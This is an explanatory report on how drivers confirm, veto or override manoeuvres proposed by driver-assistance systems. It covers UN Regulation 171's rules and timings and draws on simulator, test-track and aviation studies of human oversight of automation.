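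The oncoming car also drew attention away from the traffic behind. Another vehicle was following, but only 6 of the 27 drivers with usable eye-tracking data looked in the rear-view mirror before answering. Walch and colleagues suggest that the car should track where the driver looks, ask the driver to check behind if they haven't, and reject approvals from drivers who probably can't judge the situation. For overtaking, the system would need to look for glances ahead as well as in the mirrors, because a driver who checked only the mirror before confirming could still miss the oncoming car.

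The car can also give the driver a better view. Walch and colleagues recommend asking earlier, leaving a longer gap and moving towards the centre of the road. Pichen et al., in *Should I stay or Should I go?*, gave 27 people in a simulator a "Sneak Peek" function, which let them shift the car sideways to see past the vehicle in front before answering.

Drivers did better in an earlier experiment in which the obstacle was stationary and they had more time. In *Towards Cooperative Driving* (2016), Walch, Sieber and colleagues had 32 people watch film trailers while a simulated car drove itself towards a broken-down vehicle in its lane. The car slowed down, which gave the drivers 18 seconds in total, and offered to take a turning before the obstacle or hand over control. In half the conditions, it also offered to pass the vehicle. In 128 of the 384 trials, a no-entry sign made the car's proposals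 illegal, so the correct response was to take over.

The drivers rejected the illegal proposals in 109 of the 128 trials, a hit rate (the share of bad plans that a reviewer rejects) of 85 per cent. They rejected the legal proposals in 18 of the other 256 trials, a false rejection rate of 7 per cent. The researchers had warned them that some proposals might break traffic rules, which probably helped. Even so, ten drivers accepted at least one illegal proposal, and three of them said they had trouble interpreting the sign.

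This matters for driver assistance systems because UNECE accepts that they may not be able to follow every country's traffic rules, and treats the driver's involvement as making up for this. If forewarned drivers with 18 seconds to respond miss 15 per cent of illegal proposals, drivers on a motorway will probably miss some too.

In the 2016 study, drivers took about ten or eleven seconds to answer, roughly four times as long as in the overtaking study, although the questions were more complicated and a voice read them out. Touch was about a second and a half faster than speech, but 17 of the 32 participants preferred speech, some because they could keep their eyes on the road. The comparison favours speech, since an experimenter did the speech recognition and made no errors. The default also differed from the one in UN Regulation 171. If the driver didn't answer, the car was designed to ask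 them to take over, and to stop if there was still no response.

### Agreeing without noticing the conflict

Pilots also have to approve what automation proposes, and they too miss problems. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a conflict that the pilot should have noticed. The pilots often missed these conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so did not stop the automation from going ahead.

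*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) distinguishes conflicts over goals from conflicts over implementation. In a goal conflict, the instruction itself is wrong, such as an order to descend to an altitude above the aircraft's current one. In an implementation conflict, the automation carries out the instruction differently than the pilot expects. Pilots were particularly poor at detecting implementation conflicts, and were most likely to miss them when the automation did more than they expected.

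Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, attributes this to how pilots monitor. They check specific displays to confirm that the system is doing what they expect, so they overlook anything else it does. When a pilot enters a new runway, for example, some flight computers also delete the altitude restrictions for the descent. The pilot doesn't expect the deletion and often doesn't check for it. In one simulator study that Olson cites, nearly a quarter of the pilots who did open the page with the necessary information still missed the error, because the page was full of similar-looking numbers.

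Automation that saves pilots work can make them worse at checking. In a 1999 simulator study that Olson describes, one system loaded the controllers' instructions into the flight computer automatically. Pilots who used it were less likely to notice an order to "descend" to a higher altitude. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, they responded slowly or to the wrong problem, for instance by looking for a fault in the autopilot.

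Distrust of the automation did not protect pilots from these mistakes. Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that both high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation contributed to missed conflicts. Pilots who are wary of the system still need to know what to look for.

The tendency to check only what one expects probably carries over to driving. A driver who agrees to pass a lorry will look for a gap in the next lane, but the same confirmation might also cover a turn or a second lane change soon afterwards. UNECE requires that the driver be able to understand a proposed series of manoeuvres, and Olson and Sarter's results suggest that the display should make the less expected part at least as prominent as the rest. The effect of time pressure should also carry over, since the driver may have only seconds to decide.

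Other findings may not transfer to drivers. The pilots had to find conflicts in instructions and on instruments, whereas a driver can see a car in the next lane directly. A car approved under UN Regulation 171 also checks the gap again after the driver agrees, which should prevent some mistakes from becoming crashes. But the pilots were trained professionals, and there was something to find on every descent. A driver may confirm hundreds of good lane changes before a bad one, and attention tends to fade in the meantime. In Walch and colleagues' overtaking study, three-quarters of the drivers approved too early after 12 trials with a clear road.

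## Announcing a manoeuvre and letting the driver veto it

Drivers who have confirmed hundreds of good lane changes may come to see confirming them as a chore. A carmaker can spare them this with system-initiated manoeuvres, which go ahead unless the driver objects, but then a bad plan also goes ahead whenever the driver isn't paying attention.

A simple calculation shows how much less protection a veto gives than a confirmation. Suppose the driver attends in time to a share *a* of plans, good or bad, and lets through a share *m* of the bad plans they attend to. If the car waits for confirmation, a bad plan goes ahead only when the driver attends to it and wrongly agrees, which happens for a share *am* of bad plans. With a veto, a bad plan is stopped only when the driver attends to it and objects, so a share 1 − *a*(1 − *m*) goes ahead. The difference is 1 − *a*, the share of plans the driver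 doesn't attend to in time.

share of bad plans blocked by waiting for confirmation = 1 − a × m

share of bad plans blocked by a veto = a × (1 − m)

Requiring confirmation blocks a larger share of bad plans than allowing a veto, and the difference is 1 − a, the share of plans that the driver doesn't attend to. If a driver attends to 80 per cent of plans and misjudges a quarter of the bad ones among them, requiring confirmation blocks 80 per cent of bad plans and allowing a veto blocks 60 per cent. Better judgement raises both figures but doesn't change the 20-point difference.

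If a car waits for confirmation, the same inattention makes it miss 20 per cent of its good lane changes, and nearly all the lane changes it plans may be good. The calculation also assumes that inattentive drivers never confirm out of habit. If they do, confirmation loses some of its advantage.

### When silence counts as permission

Under UN Regulation 171, silence alone is not enough. The conditions for a system-initiated manoeuvre appear in UNECE's *Proposal for the new 01 series of amendments* (2024), which became the version in force since September 2025. Delegates changed the text before adopting it, as GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2025) records, so some details may differ in the final version. Under the proposal, a car that has to change lanes to reach an exit goes through these steps:

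1. The car needs a justifiable reason, such as following the route, keeping up with the flow of traffic or avoiding a danger.
2. It shows the driver the planned manoeuvre. The flashing indicator doesn't count as showing it.
3. It also announces the start of the lane change with a sound or vibration, unless it has determined that the driver saw the message.
4. The driver can reject the manoeuvre "in an easily accessible way", or take over the driving.
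5. If the driver does nothing, the car checks that the lane is clear and the reason still exists, as it would after a confirmation. It also checks that the driver has recently looked where the manoeuvre requires.
6. The car crosses the line.

The check on the driver's gaze in step 5 matters most for the calculation above because it prevents many of the lane changes whose announcements the driver doesn't attend to. It resembles BMW's mirror glance, except that a BMW driver is answering a question, while here the glance counts even if the driver never noticed the announcement. The proposal requires the glance to come within "an appropriate period" before the manoeuvre, but doesn't specify how long that is or whether the glance has to come after the announcement. A driver who checked the mirror out of habit and then looked down at a phone might therefore pass.

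After a veto, the car must not start the same manoeuvre again unless the circumstances change or a collision is imminent. UNECE does not define what counts as a change of circumstances. If a lorry ahead keeps changing speed, the driver might have to reject the same overtaking manoeuvre several times, and may eventually stop rejecting it.

A driver's silence can also mean different things in the same car, because the system may wait for confirmation on one road and go ahead without it on another. UNECE therefore requires a car that can start manoeuvres by itself to indicate whether it could currently do so. The car must also ask drivers, while it is stopped, to acknowledge that they have read the information about the system. It must do this at least once a month unless it can tell its users apart.

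### From blank paragraphs to ordinary roads

The original UNECE regulation mentioned system-initiated manoeuvres but left most of the conditions for them blank, with only the word "Reserved" under the general requirements and the lane-change requirements. It did require the system to give the driver enough notice to react, and at least three seconds "where possible". In 2025, the countries applying the regulation voted 41 to 0 to remove references to these manoeuvres, apparently from the original version, because readers might misinterpret them. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the task force had not yet proposed allowing such manoeuvres when it drafted this change.

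| Version of UN Regulation 171 | Date | Where the system may start a manoeuvre by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Original | In force since 22 September 2024 | Nowhere in practice, because the conditions were missing |
| First series of amendments | In force since September 2025 | On highways and their slip roads, while the system still requires hands on the wheel |
| Second series of amendments | Adopted in June 2026 | Also on other roads, and while the system allows hands-off driving |

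A highway here means a road closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. Before a lane change on such a road, the driver mostly needs to check for vehicles in the next lane.

The first series no longer contains the three-second figure. The system must instead aim to give the driver enough notice to understand both the manoeuvre and the traffic, based on the manoeuvre's complexity and the number of other road users present. It can give less notice if a collision is imminent, or if the message would conflict with information about a manoeuvre already in progress. Flexible timing is sensible for a busy interchange, where three seconds may be too short, but this provision sets no minimum notice that the approval authority could require of a manufacturer.

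In return, the first series requires a system that can start manoeuvres by itself, or allow hands-off driving, to avoid a collision in three test situations: another vehicle cuts in from the next lane, the vehicle ahead brakes, or the vehicle ahead moves out of the lane and reveals what was in front of it. For lane changes, the system must also aim to recognise bus, bicycle and taxi lanes and stay out of them.

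The second series removes both main restrictions. According to GlobalAutoRegs' (2026) summary of the proposal, it covers system-initiated manoeuvres away from highways and during hands-off driving, and stronger driver monitoring. UNECE adopted the second series in June 2026, and it should take effect around the turn of the year, since the first took effect about six months after its adoption in March 2025. The second series applies to countries that use the UN regulation, including Japan and the EU members, but not to the United States.

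On ordinary roads, drivers learn less from an announcement about what the car will do. UNECE's list of manoeuvres other than lane changes includes turning at junctions, driving through roundabouts and steering around obstacles. A driver may accept "turning left" but strongly object to the gap in oncoming traffic, which the car may not have chosen when it announces the turn. If the chance to veto ends before the car chooses the gap, the driver can prevent a wrong turn but can't stop the car from pulling out at the wrong moment.

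### How quickly the driver has to object

At 130 km/h, a car covers 108 metres in three seconds. In that time the driver has to notice the announcement, check the road and mirrors, decide, and act:

time left for a veto = notice − (noticing + checking + deciding + acting)

The table applies this to three drivers. The times are illustrative rather than measured.

| | Watching the road | Setting the navigation | Reading a phone |
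|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the announcement | 0.5 s | 1.0 s | 2.0 s |
| Checking the road and mirrors | 1.0 s | 1.5 s | 2.0 s |
| Deciding | 0.5 s | 0.5 s | 1.0 s |
| Acting | 0.5 s | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Total | 2.5 s | 3.5 s | 5.5 s |
| Result with three seconds' notice | 0.5 s to spare | 0.5 s too late | 2.5 s too late |
| Distance covered at 130 km/h | 90 m | 126 m | 199 m |

Only the driver who was already watching the road objects in time, and even the total in this column may be too low. It is close to the 2.4 seconds that drivers typically took in Walch and colleagues' overtaking study. Most of those drivers later approved too early, so a careful check may take longer.

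Hands-off driving further reduces the time a driver has to spare. If the quickest way to object is to turn the wheel, a driver whose hands are in their lap has to reach for it first. If that took an extra half second, it would use up all the time an attentive driver had to spare. UNECE recognises this problem in a related situation, when a system that allows hands-off driving tells the driver to take control. The manufacturer may not assume that the driver can respond and take hold of the wheel in less than a second, unless it can demonstrate another way of keeping the car controllable.

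The indicator normally has to be on for at least three seconds before the car crosses the line, and in the original regulation the driver's three seconds of notice also run up to that point. The same three seconds could therefore serve both purposes, and the driver would learn of the lane change at the same moment as the driver behind. A manufacturer can give the driver more notice by showing the message before switching on the indicator. It can also leave the indicator on for longer, up to the usual limit of seven seconds.

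A late veto can still help, but the car will already be moving into the next lane. In Autoware's default lane change, the car moves sideways at an average of about half a metre a second. At that speed, a driver reading a phone would object when the car was already more than a metre over the line, and stopping the manoeuvre would mean steering back.

Giving every driver 5.5 seconds' notice also has a drawback. In that time, a car approaching from behind 30 km/h faster comes 46 metres closer, so a gap that looked fine to the driver at the announcement may be too small by the end. It is probably better to adapt the notice to the driver. The car could use its gaze monitoring to start the countdown only once the driver has looked up, and drop the manoeuvre if the driver takes too long.

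### Looking away for longer than the notice lasts

The car can travel a long way before it has to warn a driver who has looked away. The table shows the latest warning times that UNECE allows at speeds above 10 km/h during hands-on driving. Manufacturers may warn sooner.

| Time since the driver looked away | What the car must have done by then | Distance covered at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Asked the driver to look at the road | 181 m |
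| 8 seconds | Repeated the request more insistently, with a sound or vibration | 289 m |
| 13 seconds | Told the driver to take control immediately | 469 m |
| 18 seconds | Begun to bring the car to a safe stop | 650 m |

Requests for the driver to put their hands back on the wheel follow a separate sequence. The car must make the first request five seconds after the driver's hands leave the wheel, but can wait up to five seconds longer if it can confirm that the driver is watching the road. A stronger request follows ten seconds after the first.

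Under the original regulation, drivers get three seconds of notice, but the first visual warning to a driver who looks away comes only after five. Suppose a driver looks down at a phone and, one second later, the car silently displays a message that it will change lanes. The car is ready to cross the line three seconds after that, one second before the first warning is due. The same could happen with any announcement made in the first two seconds of the glance.

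The ban on starting a manoeuvre with an inattentive driver closes the simplest version of this gap. UNECE counts drivers as visually disengaged when their eyes leave the areas relevant to driving, and the five seconds determine only when the warning is due. Read literally, the ban rules out the lane change in the example even though the car hasn't given a warning.

But the rule applies when the manoeuvre starts and barely covers the seconds before it. The 200-millisecond glance that can count as renewed attention may come just before the car reaches the line, which leaves the driver a fifth of a second, instead of three seconds, to check the traffic. UNECE requires the glance to be long enough for the situation but gives no other figure.

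It is also unclear which moment counts as the start. If it is when the indicator comes on, a driver could be watching the road at that moment and then look down for the next three seconds. In May 2026 GRVA, the UN working party on automated vehicles, adopted a supplement to the original regulation that, according to GlobalAutoRegs, clarifies the timing of the driver check. The supplement was due for a final vote in November.

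The first series of amendments adds several protections for system-initiated manoeuvres. One is that the car must not start such a manoeuvre within seven seconds of asking the driver to look at the road. This gives a driver who has just looked up some time to take in the traffic, but the delay applies only if the driver looked away for long enough to trigger the request. Someone who looks down for four and a half seconds, looks up briefly and looks down again may never trigger it. The regulation requires manufacturers to deal with repeated short glances away from the road, but lets them choose how.

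The sound or vibration in step 3 is more useful to this driver because they can notice it while looking down. It might cut the time they take to notice the announcement from two seconds to one, but with only three seconds' notice they would still object too late. The gaze check helps most because it is based on where the driver looked before the manoeuvre and doesn't depend on a warning. How well it works depends on how strictly approval authorities interpret "an appropriate period".

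The shorter warning times for hands-off driving don't help here, because the first series forbids system-initiated manoeuvres during hands-off driving. Wherever the car may change lanes by itself, the limit is still five seconds. With hands off, the first request to look at the road must come after 3.5 seconds at 130 km/h, rising linearly to five seconds at 60 km/h (about 4.1 seconds at 100 km/h). Even 3.5 seconds is longer than the original three seconds of notice.

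Under the proposal for the first series, the car must disable the system for at least 30 minutes if the driver is too inattentive. The limits are a single safe stop begun for an unresponsive driver, at most two orders to take control, or three escalated requests within half an hour. This may discourage drivers from testing the limits, but a driver can fail to veto a bad lane change long before reaching any of them.

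### The dispute over allowing it

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation, wanted regulators to forbid these manoeuvres before they had written the detailed rules. In *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes*, ETSC's automation expert, Mütze (2024), objected mainly that driver assistance systems make people worse at the supervision the systems depend on. He cites a 2021 study by Dunn and others in which experienced users were almost twice as likely to be distracted with the system on as when driving manually. In another 2021 study, by Reagan and others, drivers became more likely to handle a phone or take both hands off the wheel the longer they used such a system.

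Mütze also points to two fatal Tesla crashes, in Mountain View in 2018 and in Delray Beach in 2019. In Mountain View, the car steered into the area between a highway and an exit, and in Delray Beach a lorry failed to give way. In both cases, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver's overreliance on the automation was part of the probable cause. The crashes support his broader point that drivers don't reliably catch the system's mistakes. However, neither finding concerns a lane change that the car had announced, so the crashes can't show whether an announcement would have helped.

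Some researchers have suggested that Tesla drivers stayed attentive because the system often made mistakes. If that is right, Mütze argues, supervision gets worse as the system improves. Regulators would not want to require frequent failures, so they have to find another way to keep drivers attentive. Mütze doubts that cameras can do this, since a driver can watch the road while thinking about something else. Drivers may also see a hazard and fail to act because they expect the car to deal with it. This last problem is especially serious for a veto, because a driver who does nothing may have checked the car's plan or may simply trust the car.

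Mütze would prefer manufacturers to offer the same lane changes in SAE Level 3 automated driving systems, which don't need a supervisor in normal operation. He also thinks it is unfair to leave drivers responsible for a manoeuvre they didn't make. He doesn't object to emergency functions, such as steering the car to a safe place when the driver becomes unresponsive. For any other feature, he argues that regulators should wait until scientists agree it is safe.

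The first series addressed some of these concerns by restricting the manoeuvres to highways and prohibiting them during hands-off driving. The second series lifted both restrictions. When GRVA discussed it in January 2026, Norway welcomed the better driver monitoring but expressed a reservation about the rest. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026), Norway's representative thought the extensions might bring driver assistance systems too close to automated driving systems. GRVA adopted the draft despite this reservation.

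The case for system-initiated manoeuvres rests largely on comfort and on the driver's continued involvement. UNECE says in its introduction to the regulation that driver assistance systems make driving more comfortable and reduce the driver's workload, and it relies on the driver to compensate for the system's limits. Manufacturers and some governments have worked on the details together. In September 2024, the European Commission, Germany, the carmakers' association OICA and the suppliers' association CLEPA submitted a joint paper on lane changes and reaction time, according to the list of working papers for UNECE's regulation.

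Safety is a better argument for the veto than comfort. If drivers confirm lane changes by reflex, confirmation adds little safety, and checking that they glanced at the mirror might protect them better than checking only that they moved the indicator stalk. Waiting for confirmation can also be dangerous when a lane is about to end. But a manufacturer can check the driver's gaze and still require confirmation. UNECE also relies on the driver's involvement, and a veto is weakest when that involvement has lapsed.

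Evidence could settle much of this dispute, but regulators have had little of it. In January 2025, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom asked for experience from systems already on the road, according to the working papers for UNECE's regulation. A year later, China's representative asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions of the regulation were safe enough, and Norway's representative asked a similar question. The chair of the task force replied that each series of amendments added new uses and was not meant to correct safety problems in the previous one. That explains why the amendments came so quickly, but not whether the earlier versions were safe enough. GRVA's own chair added that the regulation was expected to improve safety and that the group would welcome data from all delegations, as GlobalAutoRegs reports.

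In May 2026, OICA proposed a new category of "highway-like road" on which drivers could take their hands off the wheel. These roads would have a barrier between the directions of traffic and a speed limit of at least 80 km/h, but would not be closed to pedestrians and cyclists. Norway asked what the safety benefit would be.

### Tesla's change of default

In the United States, where manufacturers don't need this kind of approval, Tesla let drivers switch from confirmation to veto in April 2019. Since late 2018, its Navigate on Autopilot feature had proposed lane changes on highways and waited for the driver to confirm them. A software update let drivers turn the confirmation off, and the car then announced a lane change and went ahead unless the driver intervened. Tesla still told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and that they were responsible, but its cars at the time checked attention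 through the steering wheel, not with a camera, and had no equivalent of the UN check that the driver had looked.

Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, tried the feature in a Tesla Model 3 the following month. The car cut in front of other vehicles without leaving enough space, and sometimes overtook in ways that would break state traffic laws. It had particular trouble with vehicles approaching quickly from behind. The testers often had to step in, and found that supervising the car was harder than changing lanes themselves. The test covered one early software version and didn't count good and bad lane changes, so it can't be used to estimate how safe Tesla's current software is. It does show that when bad plans are common, a driver with a veto has to work out within seconds, on every lane change, what the car has missed.

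Tesla's later software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), also makes turns and crosses junctions without asking the driver first. In October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened investigation PE25012 into reports that cars using the software had run red lights or driven into lanes for oncoming traffic. The investigation covers about 2.9 million vehicles. Some drivers complained that the car had given no warning of what it was about to do. The agency set out to examine whether drivers receive such warnings and have enough time to respond. By December 2025, it had counted about 80 reported violations and sent Tesla a detailed request for information. The investigation was then still a preliminary evaluation, after which the agency decides whether to close the case or investigate further.

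Approaching a red light shows why it matters that a car announces what it intends to do. At 50 km/h, a car braking gently, at 3 m/s², needs about 32 metres to stop. Without an announcement, the driver's first sign that the car won't stop is that it hasn't started braking 32 metres from the light. A driver who brakes twice as hard can still stop in 16 metres. The car covers the other 16 metres in about 1.2 seconds, which is all the time the driver has to notice the problem and reach the pedal. If the car announced two seconds earlier that it intended to drive on, the driver would have more than three seconds.

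## Intervening while the vehicle is already acting

A driver who sees that the car isn't slowing for a red light has no time to veto the plan, but can still press the brake. An override works at any point in a manoeuvre, whether or not the car announced the action. It is also the only defence against an error that the car hasn't detected, though the driver then has to spot the error without the car's help.

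### What the hands and feet can cancel

The original version of UN Regulation 171 treats the pedals and the steering wheel separately, so one input may cancel only part of the assistance.

| The driver's input | What it overrides | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Braking harder than the system | Speed control | Speed control stays off until the driver takes a separate action |
| Accelerating harder than the system | Speed control | Speed control resumes by itself |
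| Steering | Steering assistance | The system may stay active and continue steering |

The driver's input must have priority for as long as it lasts. UNECE also lets the system stay active during small steering corrections, so a driver can steer around a pothole and then let the car continue along the lane.

The effects of the two pedals are easier to confuse. Suppose a driver brakes firmly for a merging lorry and then relaxes, expecting the car to keep its distance. Braking has turned off speed control, but the steering assistance may still be working, which can make it seem that the whole system is still on. If the driver had pressed the accelerator instead, the car would have gone back to keeping its distance once the pedal was released.

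Accelerating can also take the car above the country's maximum speed limit, where the system may no longer assist. The manufacturer then has to keep the car controllable, for instance by keeping steering assistance on while the driver's hands are off the wheel.

Overriding the steering must not take more than 50 newtons, roughly the force needed to hold up a five-kilogram weight. In a bench study that OICA and CLEPA submitted to regulators, all participants agreed that people can easily handle this force. But the participants presumably expected the force, while a driver may have to overcome it unexpectedly and with one hand.

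Automatic emergency braking is a separate function that a driver assistance system is not allowed to suppress. It can also brake when there is no hazard. In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, a simulator study from 2023, 25 of 32 participants failed to override a false emergency braking with the accelerator. Half of the 32 had received information about the system like that in a car manual.

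### Feeling the plan through the steering wheel

With an ordinary override, the driver and the system take turns at steering. In haptic shared control, they both apply torque to the wheel at the same time, and the driver can feel which way the system is steering. When the wheel is held steady, a simple version works like this:

driver's torque + system's torque = torque needed to hold the wheel at its current angle

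system's torque = stiffness × (planned wheel angle − actual wheel angle)

Suppose the stiffness is 0.5 newton metres per degree, and the system starts a lane change by planning a wheel angle of 4 degrees to the left. The wheel turns left if the driver relaxes, but if the driver holds it straight, the system pulls with 2 newton metres, which is 10 newtons at the rim of a wheel with a radius of 20 centimetres. The driver can give way to this pull, hold against it or steer right. The pull gets stronger as the difference between the actual and planned wheel angles grows, so the designer also has to cap it. For this wheel, a cap of 10 newton metres would correspond to UNECE's limit of 50 newtons at the rim.

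Choosing the stiffness is harder. At 0.1 newton metres per degree, the same lane change would produce a pull of only 2 newtons, which the driver might not notice. A very stiff wheel makes the plan obvious but makes every correction difficult.

A simpler design stops applying torque to the steering wheel once the driver's torque passes a threshold. If the system's torque disappears all at once, a driver who was pushing against 8 newton metres may swerve further than intended. Reducing the torque over a short period gives the driver time to ease off.

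The advantage of haptic shared control over a message on a screen is that a driver who feels an unwanted lane change already has their hands on the wheel and can stop it. But the driver can feel only what the system has planned. If the sensors miss an obstacle, the wheel keeps holding the lane and resists a driver who starts to steer around the obstacle.

### Taking over with and without a request

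Much of the research on how fast drivers take over is about cars that ask them to. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies that measured the time from a request, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. Average times varied widely: drivers in one study braked 0.87 seconds after a conspicuous red stop sign appeared, while drivers in another took 19.8 seconds because they had a 60-second countdown and no reason to hurry.

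Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, and when they could hear or feel the request instead of only seeing it or getting no request. They were also faster if they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment, and slower if they were holding a device or doing something else that needed their eyes.

These averages are a poor guide to how quickly a driver corrects an error that the car doesn't announce. Without a request, the driver has to work out that something is wrong and that the car will not deal with it. Zhang and colleagues included some studies without a request, but only if there was a definite event from which to start timing, which there isn't when a car slowly drifts towards the edge of its lane.

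The drivers in the meta-analysis also had their hands off the wheel and their feet off the pedals, and nearly all of them were in simulators. Zhang and colleagues excluded studies that required a hand on the wheel, which many driver assistance systems require.

The slowest drivers matter most for safety, but an average also doesn't show how long they took. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that individual drivers could have taken much longer than the mean, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. A driver who never intervenes has no takeover time. The meta-analysis measured only how quickly drivers took over, not how well.

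Drivers can respond quickly but poorly even when the car asks them to take over. *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Pipkorn, 2022) describes an experiment on public roads in which 30 people each received four takeover requests. They always switched off the automation within ten seconds. But after 72 per cent of the requests they looked at the instrument panel first, and about 5 per cent of the drivers switched off the automation without looking ahead at all. The drivers' attention to the road took 15 seconds to return to the level of ordinary driving.

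Drivers do worse in studies where the automation fails without a takeover request. In the 2023 simulator study, the assistance system reached its limits in a bend, and all 32 drivers entered the oncoming lane. They took between 1.18 and 1.74 seconds to steer, partly because they first had to put their hands on the wheel. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) found that response times to a steering failure depended on how severe it was and how much else the driver had to think about. Its model predicts high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures.

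### Watching the obstacle and still hitting it

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested whether drivers who are watching the road step in when they need to. In three experiments on a Swedish test track, 106 Volvo employees supervised a car that steered and controlled its speed almost perfectly while following another car at up to 70 km/h. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved around an obstacle, either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag, leaving the driver about three seconds before reaching it.

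The first experiment showed that people supervise a good system badly without help. The 30 drivers had little instruction and no reminders to pay attention. Eleven looked away from the road or closed their eyes for more than eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Nobody crashed because the car braked by itself, but only one driver had started steering before the car braked.

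In the other two experiments, the car neither braked for the obstacle nor warned the 76 drivers about it. The drivers got reminders when they looked away for too long, and these seem to have helped keep their eyes on the road. Between 15 and 10 seconds before reaching the obstacle, they watched the road 93 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent in the first experiment. Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers (28 per cent) hit the obstacle.

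Training did not solve the problem either. The 60 drivers in the third experiment received half an hour of instruction, usually in a classroom some days beforehand. They learned that the car does not detect objects on the road, and saw a video in which the driver has to brake or steer around one. Sixteen still crashed. Half of the 60 also had to keep their hands on the wheel, and nine of them crashed, compared with seven of the other 30. The difference is too small to be meaningful, but it gives no sign that the rule helped.

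Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, re-examined the videos of the 76 drivers to see what they did in the last seconds. All but one had their eyes on the road throughout the final two seconds. About half of those who crashed never tried to steer, and a third never touched the wheel. The others who crashed reacted too late.

Trust separated the two groups most clearly. After the drive, 46 people reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the obstacle, including all 21 who crashed. None of the 26 with low trust crashed. Almost everyone who crashed had expected the car to act. One of them recalled, "At first I thought, no it might handle this".

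Victor and colleagues call this an expectation mismatch, and compare it to two badminton players who each expect the other to hit the shuttlecock. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that it delays the driver's response to an obstacle growing in view as the car approaches. A driver who is steering treats this growth as a reason to act, but one who expects the car to brake will let the obstacle grow larger first, because a car that will brake late initially looks the same as one that won't brake at all. The driver may not be able to tell which is happening until it is too late to steer around the obstacle.

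The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't fully prove it. People rated their trust after the event, so crashing may have influenced their answers. Six of the 16 drivers who crashed in the third experiment had also glanced away in the last five seconds, which was much less common among drivers who avoided the obstacle. Drivers also had little reason to fear hitting a rubbish bag on a test track. Two of the five who crashed in the second experiment said they had chosen not to intervene, and some participants reasoned that a collision in a controlled test probably wouldn't be dangerous.

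A later test by Pipkorn makes the obstacle itself a less likely explanation for the earlier crashes. Drivers met the same scenario after half an hour of automated driving, but the car asked them to take over either 18 or 9 seconds before they would have reached the obstacle. None of them crashed, although they had been free to stop watching the road. Nobody crashed in a comparison group either, where the car controlled only the speed and the driver steered. Drivers in both groups knew that they were responsible for avoiding the obstacle.

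A driver assistance system therefore cannot rely only on monitoring the driver's gaze and hands. The driver also needs to know what the car is about to do, including when it will not act to avoid an obstacle. A display of the planned path might help, since a line running straight through the rubbish bag would show the driver that the car was not going to steer around it. Victor and colleagues did not test such a display, and a driver watching the obstacle might not look at the display in time.

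Experiencing an error may not correct the expectation for long. In the second experiment, the car drifted into the next lane 15 minutes before the obstacle, a bag, appeared, and 6 of the 16 drivers did not intervene. Five of the 16 later hit the bag. These five may have regained their trust in the meantime, or may not have concluded from a steering error that the car would also miss an obstacle.

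### When stepping in makes things worse

An override can also interrupt a manoeuvre that the car was performing correctly. UNECE requires the system to aim for one continuous movement when changing lanes and to finish without undue delay, but the driver can stop the lane change at any point.

In the earlier example of a car changing lanes at 100 km/h in front of another approaching at 130 km/h, the minimum gap of 43 metres assumes that the first car keeps its speed while the second brakes at 3 m/s². If the first driver sees the second car in the mirror just as the first car crosses the line, and brakes at 5 m/s² for two seconds, the first car slows to 64 km/h. The second is then only about 20 metres behind and still closing at nearly 50 km/h, so its driver has to brake at more than 4.5 m/s² to avoid a collision. The system may not brake harder than 2 m/s² during a lane change unless a collision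 is imminent, but this limit does not apply to the driver.

Steering back into the original lane can be just as dangerous. The driver behind may have seen the indicator and already moved up into the space. Autoware computes a return path and checks whether the car can still go back safely. A startled driver has to judge this from a glance over the other shoulder, and may not check at all.

Experiments have produced different results on how often drivers intervene. In *Do you trust me?* (2023), drivers spent about two hours in a car that appeared to drive itself for most of the route, while an experimenter steered it from the back seat. On a test track, the car then braked or swerved to avoid a cardboard box while travelling at about 72 km/h. Only 2 of the 34 drivers with usable video interrupted the manoeuvre, both safely. However, the manoeuvre was fairly gentle, and the participants knew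 that an experimenter in the back could take control, which may have made them more relaxed than they would be alone.

Simulator studies summarised in the same paper found more interventions and worse results. Becker and others reported in 2022 that drivers intervened in roughly 16 to 26 per cent of cases when the car braked hard for a vehicle cutting in, and that these interventions could lead to collisions. In a 2021 study by Karakaya and Bengler, more than half of the drivers intervened while the car was performing a safe stop. When Roche and others told drivers to take over during a critical lane change, the drivers tended to leave the lane or hit an obstacle. That result shows how badly an intervention can go, but not how often drivers would choose to intervene.

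All of these experiments involved automated driving systems that drivers did not have to supervise. Drivers of assistance systems are told to step in when something looks wrong, so they may interrupt good manoeuvres more often. They also cannot wait for proof that the car has made a mistake, which is what the drivers who hit the rubbish bag did. The car could help drivers decide whether to step in by showing what it is reacting to. A driver who can see that the car is braking for a cyclist has less reason to press the accelerator.

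The automation's errors can also affect later interventions. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* is a 2024 study based on interviews with Tesla users about why they switch the automation off. One user said they avoided the system for about a month after the car braked from about 80 to 40 miles per hour on a clear motorway for no apparent reason. Users who had experienced harsh braking were more likely to disengage the system afterwards, so some of their interventions were probably responses to an earlier mistake rather than to what the car was doing at the time.

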